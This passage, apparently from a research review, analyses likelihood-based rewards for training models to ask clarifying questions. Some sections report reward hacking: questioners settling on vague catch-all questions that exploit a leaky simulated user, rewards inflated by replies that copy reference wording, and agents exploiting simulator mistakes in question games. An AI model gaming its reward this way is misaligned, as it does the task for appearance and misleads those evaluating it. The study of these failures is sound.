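In the last row of the table, the model being trained replaces the frozen scorer and nothing else changes. F1 drops from 0.795 to 0.607, and from 0.768 to 0.359 on the cases where the model asked a question. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to drift, since the score changes whenever the policy does.

Drift may be part of the reason, but it doesn't seem to explain why the model did worse than the version with neither the gain nor the bonus. If drift only made the gain useless, the model should have done about as well as the version with the bonus but no gain, which scored 0.744. The model also asked on only 23% of ambiguous queries, while that version asked on 76%.

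The model also didn't show the combination of rising reward and falling quality expected if it had learned to exploit its own scoring. Its average training reward rose only from 0.47 to 0.53, compared with 0.62 to 0.78 for the version with the frozen scorer.

The model seems to have learned little of anything. Again assuming that 16% of queries are ambiguous, the published figures imply an F1 of about 0.64 on the queries it answered directly, against 0.81 for the frozen version. The gap is partly due to the many ambiguous queries it answered directly, but even if it had scored zero on all of those, its F1 on the clear ones would be only about 0.74. The gain doesn't reward direct answers, so a fault in the gain should have affected them only indirectly.

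Normalisation could explain the poor result. Li and colleagues divide the gains by their standard deviation, which gives them the same scale whether or not they carry information, and add them to the outcome advantage with equal weight. Meaningless gains therefore add noise about as large as the useful signal, which could slow down all the learning. The result could also be a bad run. The difference of 0.188 is about twice the drop from changing the bonus, so the frozen scorer is probably better in this set-up, but its real advantage could be much smaller than 0.188.

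### Why self-scoring may have worked for Deng and colleagues

Deng and colleagues' questioner writes only questions or "NO". Its training never rewards it for writing out a user's goal, so the probability it gives to the goal changes only as a side effect. CIGAsk's model, however, is rewarded with F1 for producing the gold answer, the same text the scorer has to predict. Training therefore changes that answer's probability directly and may make the model overconfident, as in the example with the two years. In Deng and colleagues' training, the goal's log-likelihood before the question showed no trend, which fits this explanation.

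The two scores also differ because the term that Deng and colleagues subtract cancels within a group, while the one that Li and colleagues subtract depends on the question. A model that is learning to ask also learns that a reply follows a question, so it may assign less and less probability to a gold answer placed directly after a question. This would lower the subtracted term and raise the gain for any question. With the clip at 2.0 nats, good and mediocre questions could then get the same reward. This is a guess, and the flat training reward is some evidence against it.

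The size of the training steps is unlikely to be the reason, since both teams used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

The two reports also contradict each other less than they seem to. Deng and colleagues use "stable training" to mean that the reward rose steadily and that quantities such as the gradient norm and the entropy of the outputs showed no sudden jumps. These measurements don't show whether a question at step 600 earned its reward for the same reason as one at step 10. Deng and colleagues never tried a frozen scorer, so their method might have done even better with one. Running their published code with a frozen copy of Qwen3-1.7B would test this.

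### Evidence from search agents

The same choice arises in training search agents, with search results in place of user replies and the correct answer as the reference text. These agents also write the final answer, and some score themselves successfully, which weakens the first explanation above.

Wang and colleagues compute rewards from changes in the agent's own beliefs and report better accuracy than strong baselines, both on the kinds of questions used in training and on others. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) build on this method in *A2TGPO*. The agent itself scores the correct answer after each turn, with gradients stopped, which takes one extra forward pass over the answer per turn. Across seven question-answering datasets and three starting models, they report average gains over earlier reinforcement learning methods of 1.75 points on questions that need several facts and 1.69 points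 on simpler ones.

Accounts of the original formula differ, and the difference bears on drift. Chen and colleagues describe and use it as the change in the answer's length-normalised probability. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), which compares training methods for search agents, describes it as a change in log-probability. A change in probability always lies between −1 and 1. In the example with the two years, it averages 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 when the model is undecided. When the model is overconfident, the changes are 0.88 and −0.08, which also average 0.4. The overconfidence that tripled the log-likelihood gain leaves this reward unchanged, which might be why self-scoring does less damage here. However, the reward for early progress is very small. Going from 0.001 to 0.01 gives a reward of 0.009, whereas the log-likelihood gain is 2.3 nats.

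Chen and colleagues change how training uses the scores. They compare each gain only with gains at the same turn number, because conversations about the same question are much more similar at the first turn (a similarity of 0.86) than at the fifth (0.42). They also limit how far each update can move the model based on the gain, with a looser limit for turns that scored well. A wrong score then affects both the size and the direction of the update, so this method relies more on the agent's judgement of itself.

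*CIGPO* (Hao Dou, 2026) uses a frozen scorer for an agent that picks documents to read from a fixed pool. Dou gives three reasons: the reward doesn't drift, GRPO already loads the reference model, and the scores are reproducible. The software pads the contexts of all turns to one length and scores them in a single batch, which is about three times as fast as scoring them one by one.

His experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining several documents. Without the gain, F1 rose from 0.252 to 0.430 by step 50. Then the model began producing badly formatted output, and by step 150 all its outputs were invalid. Every output received the same penalty of −2, so all advantages were zero and training couldn't recover. With the gain, F1 reached 0.518 at step 200, although exact matches fell from 24.2% at step 100 to 15.0%.

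This shows that an extra reward can prevent a collapse, but Dou compares a frozen scorer with no scorer, not with self-scoring. He also argues that variation in the rewards within a group is what matters, and the gain is one way to supply it. His groups contained only two outputs, which makes ties especially likely. The frozen scorer does seem to track success, since the gains totaled 4.06 nats per conversation on average when the answer was correct and 2.10 when it was wrong.

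*TRACE* (2026) also uses a frozen copy of the starting agent, partly so that the scorer doesn't turn into another learned reward model. It rewards relative progress. If $\bar\ell_0$ is the answer's average log-probability per token at the start and $\bar\ell_k$ the one after step $k$, the value of the state is roughly

$$V_k = \log \frac{-\bar\ell_0}{-\bar\ell_k}$$

Moving from −4 to −2 nats per token therefore counts as much as moving from −0.4 to −0.2.

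Other papers use the current model. *TreeHCA* (2026) has the agent score the correct answer before and after each turn. If the score drops, the software returns to the point before that turn and samples alternatives. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly uses the current model's scores to decide which partial searches to continue. Drift should matter less here, because a wrong score wastes some samples but doesn't directly reward a bad action. The current model's scores may even be more useful than another model's, since they show where this agent is stuck now. *InfoPO* also scores with the model in training, but it needs no reference answer.

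### Checking a frozen scorer, or training a separate one

A frozen scorer can become outdated as the questioner learns to hold conversations unlike any the scorer was trained on. *EDIT* (2026), which trains models to grade answers according to set rules, measures this kind of drift. During training, it uses a frozen copy of the fine-tuned grader to estimate, at each step of the reasoning, which mark the model is likely to give. On 200 biology test cases, the trained grader's estimates stayed close to the frozen copy's, with an average KL divergence of 0.026. With ordinary GRPO training, the divergence was about twice as large and grew over the course of the reasoning. EDIT's training ties the model to the frozen copy, so a questioner without that tie could drift further. The same measurement on a questioner would show whether its frozen scorer still represents it.

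Another option is to train a scorer. *PRInTS* (2025) does this for search agents. To label a step, the software restarts the agent several times from just before the step and several times from just after it, and compares how often the agent reaches the correct answer. A separate model then learns to predict these differences. The label measures whether the agent can use the new information, which likelihood only approximates. But this method requires many complete runs for every step, and another model to train and keep in memory. For clarifying questions, it would also need a simulated user for every restart.

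A larger off-the-shelf model can score replies without extra training. It should understand more replies and have better-calibrated probabilities, which would bring the expected gain closer to the true information in the reply. The scorer has to return probabilities for text it didn't write, so an open model is the safest choice. But a larger model could reward replies that the smaller questioner can't use. If a user explains a tax situation in technical terms, a strong scorer may find the gold response much more likely, while a 3B questioner answers no better than before.

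How much the choice of scorer matters depends on how often scorers disagree about which question is best. Li and colleagues' results can't show this, because each of their scorers judged a different model's dialogues. The Twenty Questions study by Auzina and colleagues scored the same transcripts with two Qwen3 models, and both tended to favour the games that ended in a correct guess. But two scorers can agree on that and still prefer different questions at a given turn. A direct test would score the eight questions that Deng and colleagues' software samples at each decision point with the original questioner, the trained questioner, the agent and a much larger model, and count how often the top choice changes. This needs only forward passes over existing dialogues.

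## What depending on one reference text does to the questions

Even a better scorer would score the same reference text, which is usually just one of many answers that would serve the user equally well. Part of that text follows from what the user wants, and the rest from choices its writer happened to make, but the reward counts a gain in likelihood on either part equally.

### Two equally good dishes

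For example, a vegetarian might ask for a pasta recipe and be equally happy with pesto or aubergine. The writer of the gold response chose the aubergine dish. The invented numbers below treat each dish as a single token to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Point in the conversation | Aubergine | Pesto | Meat dishes | Chance of a dish the user would like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any question | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
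| After "Do you eat meat?" and "No" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| After "Do you like aubergine?" and "Yes" | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The question about meat is better because it leaves only dishes that suit the user. But its reward is log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 nats, while the reward for the question about aubergine is log(0.7/0.2) = 1.25. If the writer had picked pesto, the reward for the meat question would still be 0.92, but the reward for the aubergine question would be log(0.1/0.2) = −0.69, even though the user's wishes and replies would be the same.

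If the writer picks each dish half the time, the aubergine question averages 0.28 nats, and over many users training still favours the question about meat, so the single reference mostly adds noise. A writer with a favourite dish is a bigger problem, because the aubergine question gets a higher average reward once the writer picks aubergine for more than about 83% of such users. Language models write the gold responses in STaR-GATE and TO-GATE, and *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) cites several studies in which such models kept to a narrow range of outputs even when many were valid.

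The extra reward for the aubergine question comes from an error by the scoring model. The simulated user doesn't know which dish the writer of the gold response picked, and the writer never saw the dialogue, so "Yes" carries no information about that choice. A perfectly calibrated scorer would not change the relative probabilities of pesto and aubergine. An ordinary language model raises the probability of aubergine after the "Yes", because people who discuss aubergine with an assistant often get an aubergine recipe.

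### Zara's sailing and her letters

Better calibration doesn't help when the writer took an unnecessary detail from the persona, because the simulated user also has that detail and can reveal it. The gold response that Andukuri and colleagues publish for Zara, an astrophysicist who wants to prepare for a job interview, includes several such details. According to her persona, she is at a research facility in the Andes, learned to sail from her father in Croatia, and exchanges enigmatic letters with a stranger who once sent a message in a bottle.

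GPT-4 made good use of one of these facts. Because Zara lives somewhere remote, the gold response assumes the interview will be virtual and advises her to check her internet connection. The other details only add comparisons to advice that anyone could use. The response tells her to prepare for unexpected questions, "much like the enigmatic letters", and to find a calming routine, just as sailing calms her.

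GPT-4's instructions told it to leave out irrelevant aspects of the user's personality, but they also described it as skilled at tailoring answers to hobbies and relationships.

Suppose that a reply about sailing raises the probability of the word "sailing" in the gold response from 0.001 to 0.2, which adds log(200) = 5.3 nats to the log-likelihood. A reply about the Andes might double the probability of five words in the sentence about the virtual interview, which adds 3.5 nats. "What do you do in your free time?" then earns a higher reward than "Where will you be during the interview?", although only the second question changes the advice.

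Averaging over users doesn't correct this if GPT-4 works hobbies into its answers for many personas. The questioner would learn that asking about hobbies earns a reward, whatever the request.

The published dialogues give only weak evidence that this happened. When the version of STaR-GATE trained on gold responses asked Zara about her free time, she mentioned sailing, her father and the Croatian town, but the full method asked about the job. The prompt for every version also told the questioner to find out about interests and social life, so a question about hobbies may not have come from the reward.

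A single reference can also give a useful question too little credit. Zara's gold response tells her to be ready to discuss her research in detail, but does not mention her trouble explaining ideas simply, a weakness that Mixtral invented for her in the dialogue. The question that drew out this weakness could therefore receive very little reward, although it led to the best advice.

### What cancels between dialogues

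All ten dialogues about one request and persona compete on the same gold response. The difference between the scores of two of them, $s_1$ and $s_2$, is a sum over the tokens $g_j$ of that response:

$$\log S(G \mid x, s_1) - \log S(G \mid x, s_2) = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \log \frac{S(g_j \mid x, s_1, g_{<j})}{S(g_j \mid x, s_2, g_{<j})}$$

Here $g_{<j}$ stands for the tokens before $g_j$. A token that is equally probable after both dialogues contributes log 1 = 0, so most of the gold response's fixed style cancels, including the greeting, the "Good luck!" at the end and the habit of writing in full paragraphs. An odd style lowers every dialogue's score by about the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. The word "sailing" does affect the comparison when only one of the two dialogues mentions the hobby.

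Style cancels out only to the extent that the dialogues affect it equally. The control with the wrong persona suggested that a personal conversation may make a personal style more likely.

The order in which the gold response mentions facts also affects which questions are rewarded, because teacher forcing gives the scoring model the earlier part of the response along with the dialogue. Zara's response begins with her background as an astrophysicist, so her profession is in the model's context for the rest of the text even if the dialogue never touched on it. A question about her profession therefore earns most of its credit at that first mention. If the response had opened with her remote location, part of that credit would have shifted to the first mention of the Andes.

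### Full responses, goal statements and short answers

The three kinds of reference text differ in how much their writers are free to choose.

| Reference text | Valid alternatives for one user | Source | If it is wrong | If the user's wishes are unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | Practically unlimited | GPT-4, from the persona and the request | Questions that lead towards a poor answer earn more | The writer and the simulated user each invent something |
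| Goal statement | One set of facts in many wordings | The benchmark's instructions, rewritten by a language model | Errors distort the credit for some facts | The simulated user says it doesn't remember |
| Short answer | One fact in a few wordings | The dataset's annotators | Good questions can lose reward | The dataset picks one reading anyway |

A mediocre full response may do little harm as the reference, as the experiment with Llama-3-8B's gold responses suggested. A shorter reference has less room for unnecessary detail, but an error in it matters more. Suppose a user means the 2019 figure and the dataset wrongly lists the 2018 figure as the answer. The questioner asks for the year, the user says 2019, and the probability of the listed answer drops from 0.5 to 0.05. The right question then scores −2.3 nats, which CIGAsk would clip to −0.5.

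One example from Deng and colleagues leaves the customer's wish unsettled because it names no replacement for an office chair. A shop assistant would ask which chair the customer wants instead. But the simulated user is told to invent nothing and to say it doesn't remember when a detail is missing, so this sensible question can't reveal anything about the replacement. The scored text also contains the phrase "high-back to none", which no sensible reply would make more likely.

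Real users often haven't decided what they want, and a good question can help them decide. None of the three reference types can reward that help, because each one fixes what the user wants before the conversation starts.

However, a goal statement can express a wish that depends on circumstances, such as Mei Davis's rule about whichever option saves more money, while a full response has to commit to one outcome.

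### Long and short references in other kinds of training

Other researchers have used the same kind of reward to train models to reason, with the reasoning in place of the dialogue. *GeneralThinker* (2026) replaces the model's final answer with the correct one and uses the correct answer's log-likelihood as a reward, because a right-or-wrong mark gives too little guidance. Relying on a single reference does little harm when a question has one correct answer.

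Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared short and long references. They trained a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with about 3 billion parameters, to reason before answering. The reward was the log-probability of the reference answer given the reasoning. Two of the four datasets had short mathematical answers as references, while the other two had mostly long ones, either mathematical proofs or replies to everyday instructions.

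With short answers, the log-probability reward worked about as well as marking answers right or wrong. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Llama solved 43.3% with the log-probability reward and 42.7% with right-or-wrong marks, and Qwen solved 56.8% and 55.9% respectively. These figures are averages over two training runs and are based on each model's most probable answer. When the models sampled their answers at random instead, the log-probability reward did worse, with Llama solving 34.7% compared with 41.4% under right-or-wrong marks.

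When the answers were long, the models almost stopped reasoning. The reasoning Llama wrote before proofs shrank from 474 tokens to 9, and Qwen's shrank from 226 to 5, including formatting. The models then predicted the proofs about as well as models that Kwiatkowski and colleagues had fine-tuned on them without any reasoning. Penalizing short reasoning kept it long but made the results worse.

Questioners trained on gold responses may still ask questions, because a user's reply brings in facts that the model couldn't work out for itself, while reasoning only rearranges what it already has. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also trained the model to write the reference answer directly, which is not how STaR-GATE uses its gold responses. Still, their result shows that useful material placed before a long text can have little effect on that text's likelihood. One explanation they give is that a model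 can work things out while it processes a long answer. If that is right, a questioner that is free not to ask might learn to ask too little when the reference is long, but nobody has tested this.

They also tried the plain probability of the reference instead of its logarithm. It worked for short answers, but on the proofs the models learned almost nothing, because the probability of a long text is practically zero whatever comes before it. Some search agents use rewards based on probability, which would fail with full gold responses for the same reason.

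Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, studied a task with a huge number of valid texts. They trained Qwen3-8B to write what a particular person would say next, either in a chat with an assistant or in a Reddit discussion. Each training case has one real reply, although the same person could have said many other things. They compared three rewards:

- the log-probability of the real reply, divided by its length
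- a language model's rating of how closely the generated reply matches the content of the real one
- a "Turing" reward, for which a language model sees both replies and rates which one the person more likely wrote.

When a second language model judged the results, the log-probability version did worse than the other two, and the researchers left it out of their test with people. In that test, 360 participants saw a person's history and two replies and picked the one they thought the person had written. In chats, they picked the Turing-trained model's reply over the real one 57% of the time and the similarity-trained model's reply 50% of the time. On Reddit, the figures were 50% and 52%.

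The evidence against log-probability is weaker than it looks. It did worse only in a language model's ratings, and the main rating closely resembles the Turing reward. The researchers also dropped the original method's extra fine-tuning on the real replies because training was more stable without it. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues, who designed the method, had found that it beat rewards from a judge.

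The comparison applies only partly to clarifying questions. A user simulator has to write text like the reference, so an unusual reference directly teaches it the wrong thing. A questioner never writes the reference and only needs its questions to be ranked fairly. The reference writer's arbitrary choices still affect that ranking, but the style of the text matters much less.

### Rewriting goals into a standard form

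Deng and colleagues rewrite the goals before training, which removes some of the arbitrary content. The rewriting deletes personality descriptions but keeps every specific value, such as a street address, in case the user mentions it. One customer's original goal calls her "messy, creative, outgoing, rigid, cautious", which the rewritten goal omits. A question that revealed her untidiness would no longer get any reward for doing so.

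The same idea would solve the problem with the two dishes, because the reference text would describe what all good answers have in common. If the text were "I want a vegetarian pasta dish and any sauce is fine", the user's reply to the question about meat would raise its likelihood, and the reply to the question about aubergine would have little effect on it.

Such a statement is easy to write for a shop exchange, where the goal is a list of facts. For Zara's interview, someone would have to choose which parts of her persona matter. GPT-4 made the same choice when it wrote her gold response, and it kept the letters. A rewriting step can also add errors, as the chair example shows. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their reward needs the true goals, which are available only in controlled environments, and suggest exploring weaker supervision.

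### Several references for one user

Another remedy is to write several good references for the same user and combine their likelihoods. With references $G_1, \dots, G_K$ and context $c$, there are three obvious ways:

$$\text{mean: } \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \log S(G_k \mid c) \qquad \text{maximum: } \max_k \log S(G_k \mid c) \qquad \text{log-mean-exponential: } \log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} S(G_k \mid c)$$

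The log-mean-exponential averages the probabilities, then takes the logarithm. In the pasta example, both vegetarian dishes now count as references, and there is a third exchange in which the questioner offers an aubergine recipe and the user accepts. The table gives the gain over the starting point, where each dish has a probability of 0.2.

| Exchange | Aubergine, pesto afterwards | Mean | Maximum | Log-mean-exponential |
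|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you eat meat?" "No" | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| "Do you like aubergine?" "Yes" | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.28 | 1.25 | 0.69 |
| "Shall I suggest an aubergine dish?" "Yes, please" | 0.98, 0.02 | −0.36 | 1.59 | 0.92 |

The maximum still gives the questions about aubergine the highest score. The mean gives the third exchange a lower score because pesto has become unlikely, even though the exchange leads to a dish the user will enjoy. The log-mean-exponential depends only on the total probability of acceptable dishes, so it gives the first and third exchanges the same score. It is the right choice for short references.

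For full responses, the log of the average likelihood is close to the maximum log-likelihood. Suppose two gold responses of 200 tokens have log-likelihoods of −200 and −215 nats. The second is about three million times less probable, so it adds almost nothing to the average, and the result is −200.7. Dividing each log-likelihood by the response's length first changes the values to −1.00 and −1.075. The two responses then count almost equally, so the result is close to the mean of these values.

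The mean suits full responses better than single dishes. If five writers each wrote a gold response for Zara and only one mentioned sailing, that word would add 5.3 / 5 = 1.06 nats to the mean. Advice about the virtual interview that appeared in all five would still add 3.5, so the question about her location would earn the higher reward. This works only if the writers choose incidental details independently. Five responses from GPT-4 with the same prompt might all mention sailing.

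STaR-GATE, TO-GATE, CIGAsk and Deng and colleagues' clarifier all use one reference text per case. Using more would not require more conversations, but with five per case, STaR-GATE would need 127,500 gold responses instead of 25,500, and 625,000 scoring passes per round instead of 125,000.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran the closest published test of the log-mean-exponential. One method they tested, JEPO, averages the probability of a single reference over four samples of reasoning. They found no strong difference between JEPO and the plain log-probability and concluded that the extra complexity wasn't worth it. But JEPO averages over ways of reaching one text, so the result gives little evidence about averaging over several good texts.

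### Sets of valid answers

Some datasets already list several valid answers to each ambiguous question, and Saparina and Lapata train on them directly. Their model, built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, lists up to five readings of the request, each with its own answer, and the user picks one instead of answering a clarifying question.

Software pairs the model's answers with the valid ones, one to one, so repeating an answer doesn't raise the reward. For an ambiguous request, the reward is roughly the share of valid answers the model found. For a clear request, it is roughly the share of the model's answers that are correct.

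On ambiguous AbgCoQA questions, the trained model gave all the valid answers 61% of the time, compared with 46% for the same model with only a prompt and 20% for a version fine-tuned on the answers. But it gave too many answers, and about 59% of its answers to clear questions were judged incorrect or unnecessary. On AmbiQT, a set of ambiguous database queries that it hadn't trained on, it found every valid query 49% of the time, compared with 9% for the fine-tuned version. Saparina and Lapata think that clarifying questions may work better when a request has more than five readings.

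Such a set can't simply replace the single reference in clarification training. The two pasta dishes would both suit one user, but the valid answers to an ambiguous question are right for different users. Suppose the 2018 and 2019 figures for the operating loss each have a probability of 0.5, and the user then says 2019. The probabilities become 0 and 1, but their average is still 0.5, so a reward that used the log-mean-exponential of both answers would be zero even though the question resolved the ambiguity.

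The set of valid answers is more useful as a source of simulated users. The software could create one user per valid answer, ask each the same clarifying question and average the gains. The score would then no longer depend on which user happened to be simulated. This would take little extra compute, because ambiguous questions in AbgCoQA have 2.2 valid answers on average and never more than four.

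Each simulated user could still have several references, all different wordings of that user's answer. AbgCoQA's standard scoring already does something similar. It compares each prediction with three gold answers to allow for differences in wording, and keeps the best match.

Saparina and Lapata point out that such sets arise naturally when annotators disagree. Before using them to train a questioner, someone would have to separate disagreements that provide several references for one user, such as different dishes suggested for the same vegetarian, from those that represent different users, such as different interpretations of which year "last year" means.

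## Replies that repeat the reference's wording

A reply can raise the likelihood of the reference text by revealing what the user wants or by repeating the reference's wording. Language models give high probability to strings that already appear in their context. Once a conversation contains "gray leather sneakers", for example, "sneakers" becomes very likely the next time the model reads "gray leather". A question therefore gets a higher reward when the reply uses the reference's own words than when it uses a paraphrase that would help a person just as much.

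Suppose the questioner asks about the sauce in the pasta example, where the reference text is "Vegetarian pesto pasta". One user answers "Pesto, please" and another asks for "the green one with basil and pine nuts". Suppose the first reply raises the probability of "pesto" from 0.1 to 0.9 and the second raises it from 0.1 to 0.6. The rewards are 2.20 and 1.79 nats, although a cook would make the same dish for both users. The gap is small because the scoring model can infer the sauce from the second reply. It grows when the reference contains a name, a number or an odd phrase that nobody could guess from a description.

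### Meaning and wording

Part of this extra reward would remain even if the scoring model's probabilities were exactly right. A reference text $G$ has a meaning $M$, which is what the user wants, and a wording $W$. The mutual information between the text and the reply splits in the same way:

$$I(G; A \mid Q, x) = I(M; A \mid Q, x) + I(W; A \mid M, Q, x)$$

The first term is what the reply reveals about the user's wishes. The second is what the reply reveals about the reference's phrasing to someone who already knows those wishes. A real user has never read the reference, so their reply doesn't depend on its phrasing and the second term is zero. A simulated user may have the reference, or the description it came from, in its prompt. Its replies then tend to reuse the same phrases, and the questioner earns reward for eliciting them.

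### The sneaker reply, token by token

Deng and colleagues attribute the payment question's reward to the gift card number. But before giving the number, the simulated customer, who was asked only about payment, described the whole exchange again, from "black, synthetic sneakers size 6" to "gray, leather sneakers size 10". The scored goal has the same words in a different order: "Sneakers size 6, black, synthetic to size 10, gray, leather".

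| Part of the scored goal | Payment exchange | Confirmation exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name, postcode, order number | Absent | Absent |
| Old shoes: size 6, black, synthetic | In the reply | Absent |
| New shoes: size 10, gray, leather | In the question and the reply | In the question and the reply |
| Gift card number | In the reply | Absent |
| Reward per token | 0.6496 | −0.0543 |

The confirmation exchange mentions the new shoes twice but received a slightly negative reward. Repeating those words probably added little, presumably because the conversation already contained them. If so, the difference between the two rewards comes mostly from the gift card and the old shoes, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

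A rough estimate suggests that the gift card number accounts for only part of the gain. Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so the goal is about 60 tokens long and the total gain is about 39 nats. A model with no idea of the seven digits would give each one a probability of about 0.1. If the reply raises each to nearly 1, the digits add 7 × 2.30 = 16 nats, and the "gift_card_" before them might add another five. That leaves about 18 nats, nearly half, for the old shoes and the order of the reply, which runs from the old pair to the new pair to the payment, like the goal.

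The digits were worth more than estimated if the model had confidently expected some other number, and less if an earlier lookup had already brought up the customer's gift card. Scoring two shorter replies, one with only the card number and one with only the shoes, would give a better estimate and take two more forward passes.

The questioner deserves little credit for whatever the mention of the old shoes added to the reward. Another sample from the same simulated user might have given only the card number, and the same question would then have received a lower reward.

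### Long numbers and short preferences

Identifiers can account for most of the reward even when the user repeats nothing else from the reference. The next table uses invented probabilities for a customer whose goal includes an exchange paid for with a gift card.

| Question | Reply | Scored tokens affected | Probability of each token | Gain in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Return or exchange?" | "Exchange" | 1 | 0.5 → 0.98 | 0.67 |
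| "Which gift card?" | The seven-digit number | 7 | 0.1 → 0.99 | 16.05 |
| "Which gift card?" | "The one I used last time" | 7 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0 |

The reward for the card number is 24 times the reward for the choice between a return and an exchange. But a wrong choice between those two ruins the whole task, while a shop can usually look up a gift card. Dividing both gains by the length of the goal leaves their ratio unchanged. A reply's usefulness can differ from the amount of information it contains, which is 16 nats here because the number picks out one card from ten million possibilities. In the third row, the shop could identify the card from its records, but the reply gives the scoring model no digits to copy.

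Olivia Lopez's goal has the same imbalance. Of its roughly 60 tokens, 19 are digits of her postcode, order number and gift card number. The size, colour and material she wants take up four.

For agents that call tools, some of this extra reward is deserved, because an agent can put an exact identifier straight into a tool call but has to look it up if the user gives only a description.

But a reward that favours identifiers also favours asking for personal details. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, warn that somebody could steer a model trained to ask questions into requesting personal information that the task doesn't need. Their reward counts facts instead of scoring text. Each training request comes with a list of hidden facts, and a question earns reward for the number of new facts in the reply, up to a cap. In the table above, the card number and the choice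 of an exchange would each count as one fact. The wording of the reply would not matter as long as the software recognised the fact.

### What each simulated user can repeat

How much a simulated user can copy depends on what its prompt contains.

| | STaR-GATE | Clarifier by Deng and colleagues | CIGAsk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulated user's prompt contains | The persona, the request and the conversation | The customer's full instructions and the conversation | The unclear question, the intended question and the assistant's question |
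| Scored text | A full response that GPT-4 wrote from the same persona | A cleaned-up version of the same instructions | The dataset's short answer |
| Wording they share | Some phrases from the persona | Nearly everything, including names and numbers | Practically nothing on the financial questions |

The clarifier is the most exposed to this problem. Its simulated user is told to rephrase its instructions in its own words, but a card number or shoe size can't be rephrased, and the reply in the sneaker example barely rephrased the rest.

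In STaR-GATE, the simulated user never sees the gold response, but both are based on the same persona. Zara's persona mentions her urge to "unravel the universe's greatest mysteries", and two of the replies that Andukuri and colleagues publish repeat this almost word for word. The repetition doesn't raise the reward, because GPT-4 didn't use the phrase in the gold response. GPT-4 did take "enigmatic letters" from the persona, so a reply that used those words would have raised the reward by matching the gold response's wording. Copying from the persona therefore raises the reward only when the simulated user and GPT-4 happen to pick the same phrase.

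CIGAsk's scoring model also copies, but more usefully. In the operating loss example, it copies the answer from the table rather than from the reply. The intended question specifies December 31, 2019, and the gold answer is 73,260. The reply gives only the date, which the scoring model can use to find the right column.

This works only if the simulated user doesn't give the answer away. On the financial questions, the rule that GPT-4o must never give numbers should prevent that, but Li and colleagues don't publish their prompts for the other two datasets. One of those datasets consists of general search queries, and GPT-4o may know many of the answers from its training. If it named the answer in a reply, the gold answer would become almost certain, and even a poor question would get close to the maximum reward.

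The same problem can also arise in training without a reference text. *InfoPO* rewards a turn by how much the user's feedback raises the probability of the agent's own next action. If the agent begins its next message by repeating what the user just told it, those words are likely only with the feedback in the context, so the turn earns a high reward. In a check in *InfoPO*, high rewards were concentrated on steps relevant to the task, which suggests that such repetition wasn't the main source of high rewards there.

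### Vague questions that drew out the goal

Repetition becomes a bigger problem when the simulated user volunteers the reference text piece by piece. Deng and colleagues saw this in preliminary experiments, when they trained the questioner with the ordinary simulated user they later used for testing. Its instructions tell it to reveal information gradually, and it answered generic questions, such as whether there was any additional information, by revealing the next part of its hidden goal.

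The questioner quickly settled on asking such questions repeatedly. They earned high rewards in training, but the strategy failed in more complex cases that required a precise question, and the dialogues fell into unnatural loops. Deng and colleagues give no figures for these experiments.

A catch-all question like "Anything else?" is rewarded because it draws out whatever the customer hasn't yet mentioned, often in the words of the goal. A specific question like "Which colour would you like?" gets no reward if the customer has no preference or has already mentioned one. The reward formula works as intended here, because the replies to catch-all questions are informative about the goal. The problem is that the simulated user answers vague questions more fully than the designers want.

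This is why Deng and colleagues train with their strict simulated user. They prompt it to answer vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", or to ask the questioner to be more specific. If the questioner outputs the placeholder text for a question instead of a real one, the simulated user is supposed to reply "Who are you talking to?" This rule suggests that the small model sometimes copied its instructions instead of writing a question.

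The reply "No, that's all" is often untrue, since the customer may have several wishes left. If the scoring model treats the reply as true, it will lower the probability of the remaining wishes, and the vague question may then score below abstention. This would teach the questioner to avoid vague questions much faster than a reward of zero would.

The strict user also has a drawback, because broad questions can be useful with real people. Suppose a customer contacts a shop about shoes and also wants to change her delivery address. A shop assistant who asks "Is there anything else?" will probably hear about the address, but one who asks only specific questions might not. A questioner trained with the strict user learns that broad questions achieve nothing. STaR-GATE takes the opposite approach, with a prompt that requires open-ended questions and a simulated user that answers them in detail.

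Deng and colleagues don't report whether the strict training made the questioner miss useful broad questions. A better compromise would be a simulated user that answers broad questions about as often and as fully as real customers do, although building one would require data on how customers respond.

The strict prompt also does little to prevent copying. It controls when the simulated user gives information, but its only rule about wording is the instruction to rephrase. The payment question in the sneaker case was specific, so the simulated user would answer it under the strict rules too, and could still repeat the goal's words.

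### How often simulated users give away too much

The papers on STaR-GATE, CIGAsk and Deng and colleagues' clarifier don't report how much of the reward came from replies that repeated the reference's wording. Studies have looked at how readily other simulated users reveal hidden facts, which is a related problem.

*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) trains models partly on question games, such as Twenty Questions and guessing a city, in which another language model knows the secret. In a manual check of 200 randomly chosen successful games, the researchers found three (1.5%) in which the agent had exploited a mistake by that model. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 4%. GPT-4o-mini frequently gave away the secret, but the researchers never saw GPT-4o do so.

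Even rare leaks could affect training when the reward is a likelihood gain. A reply that contains the secret word produces close to the largest possible gain, so training makes the question before it more common. If that question tends to cause leaks, leaks become more common too.

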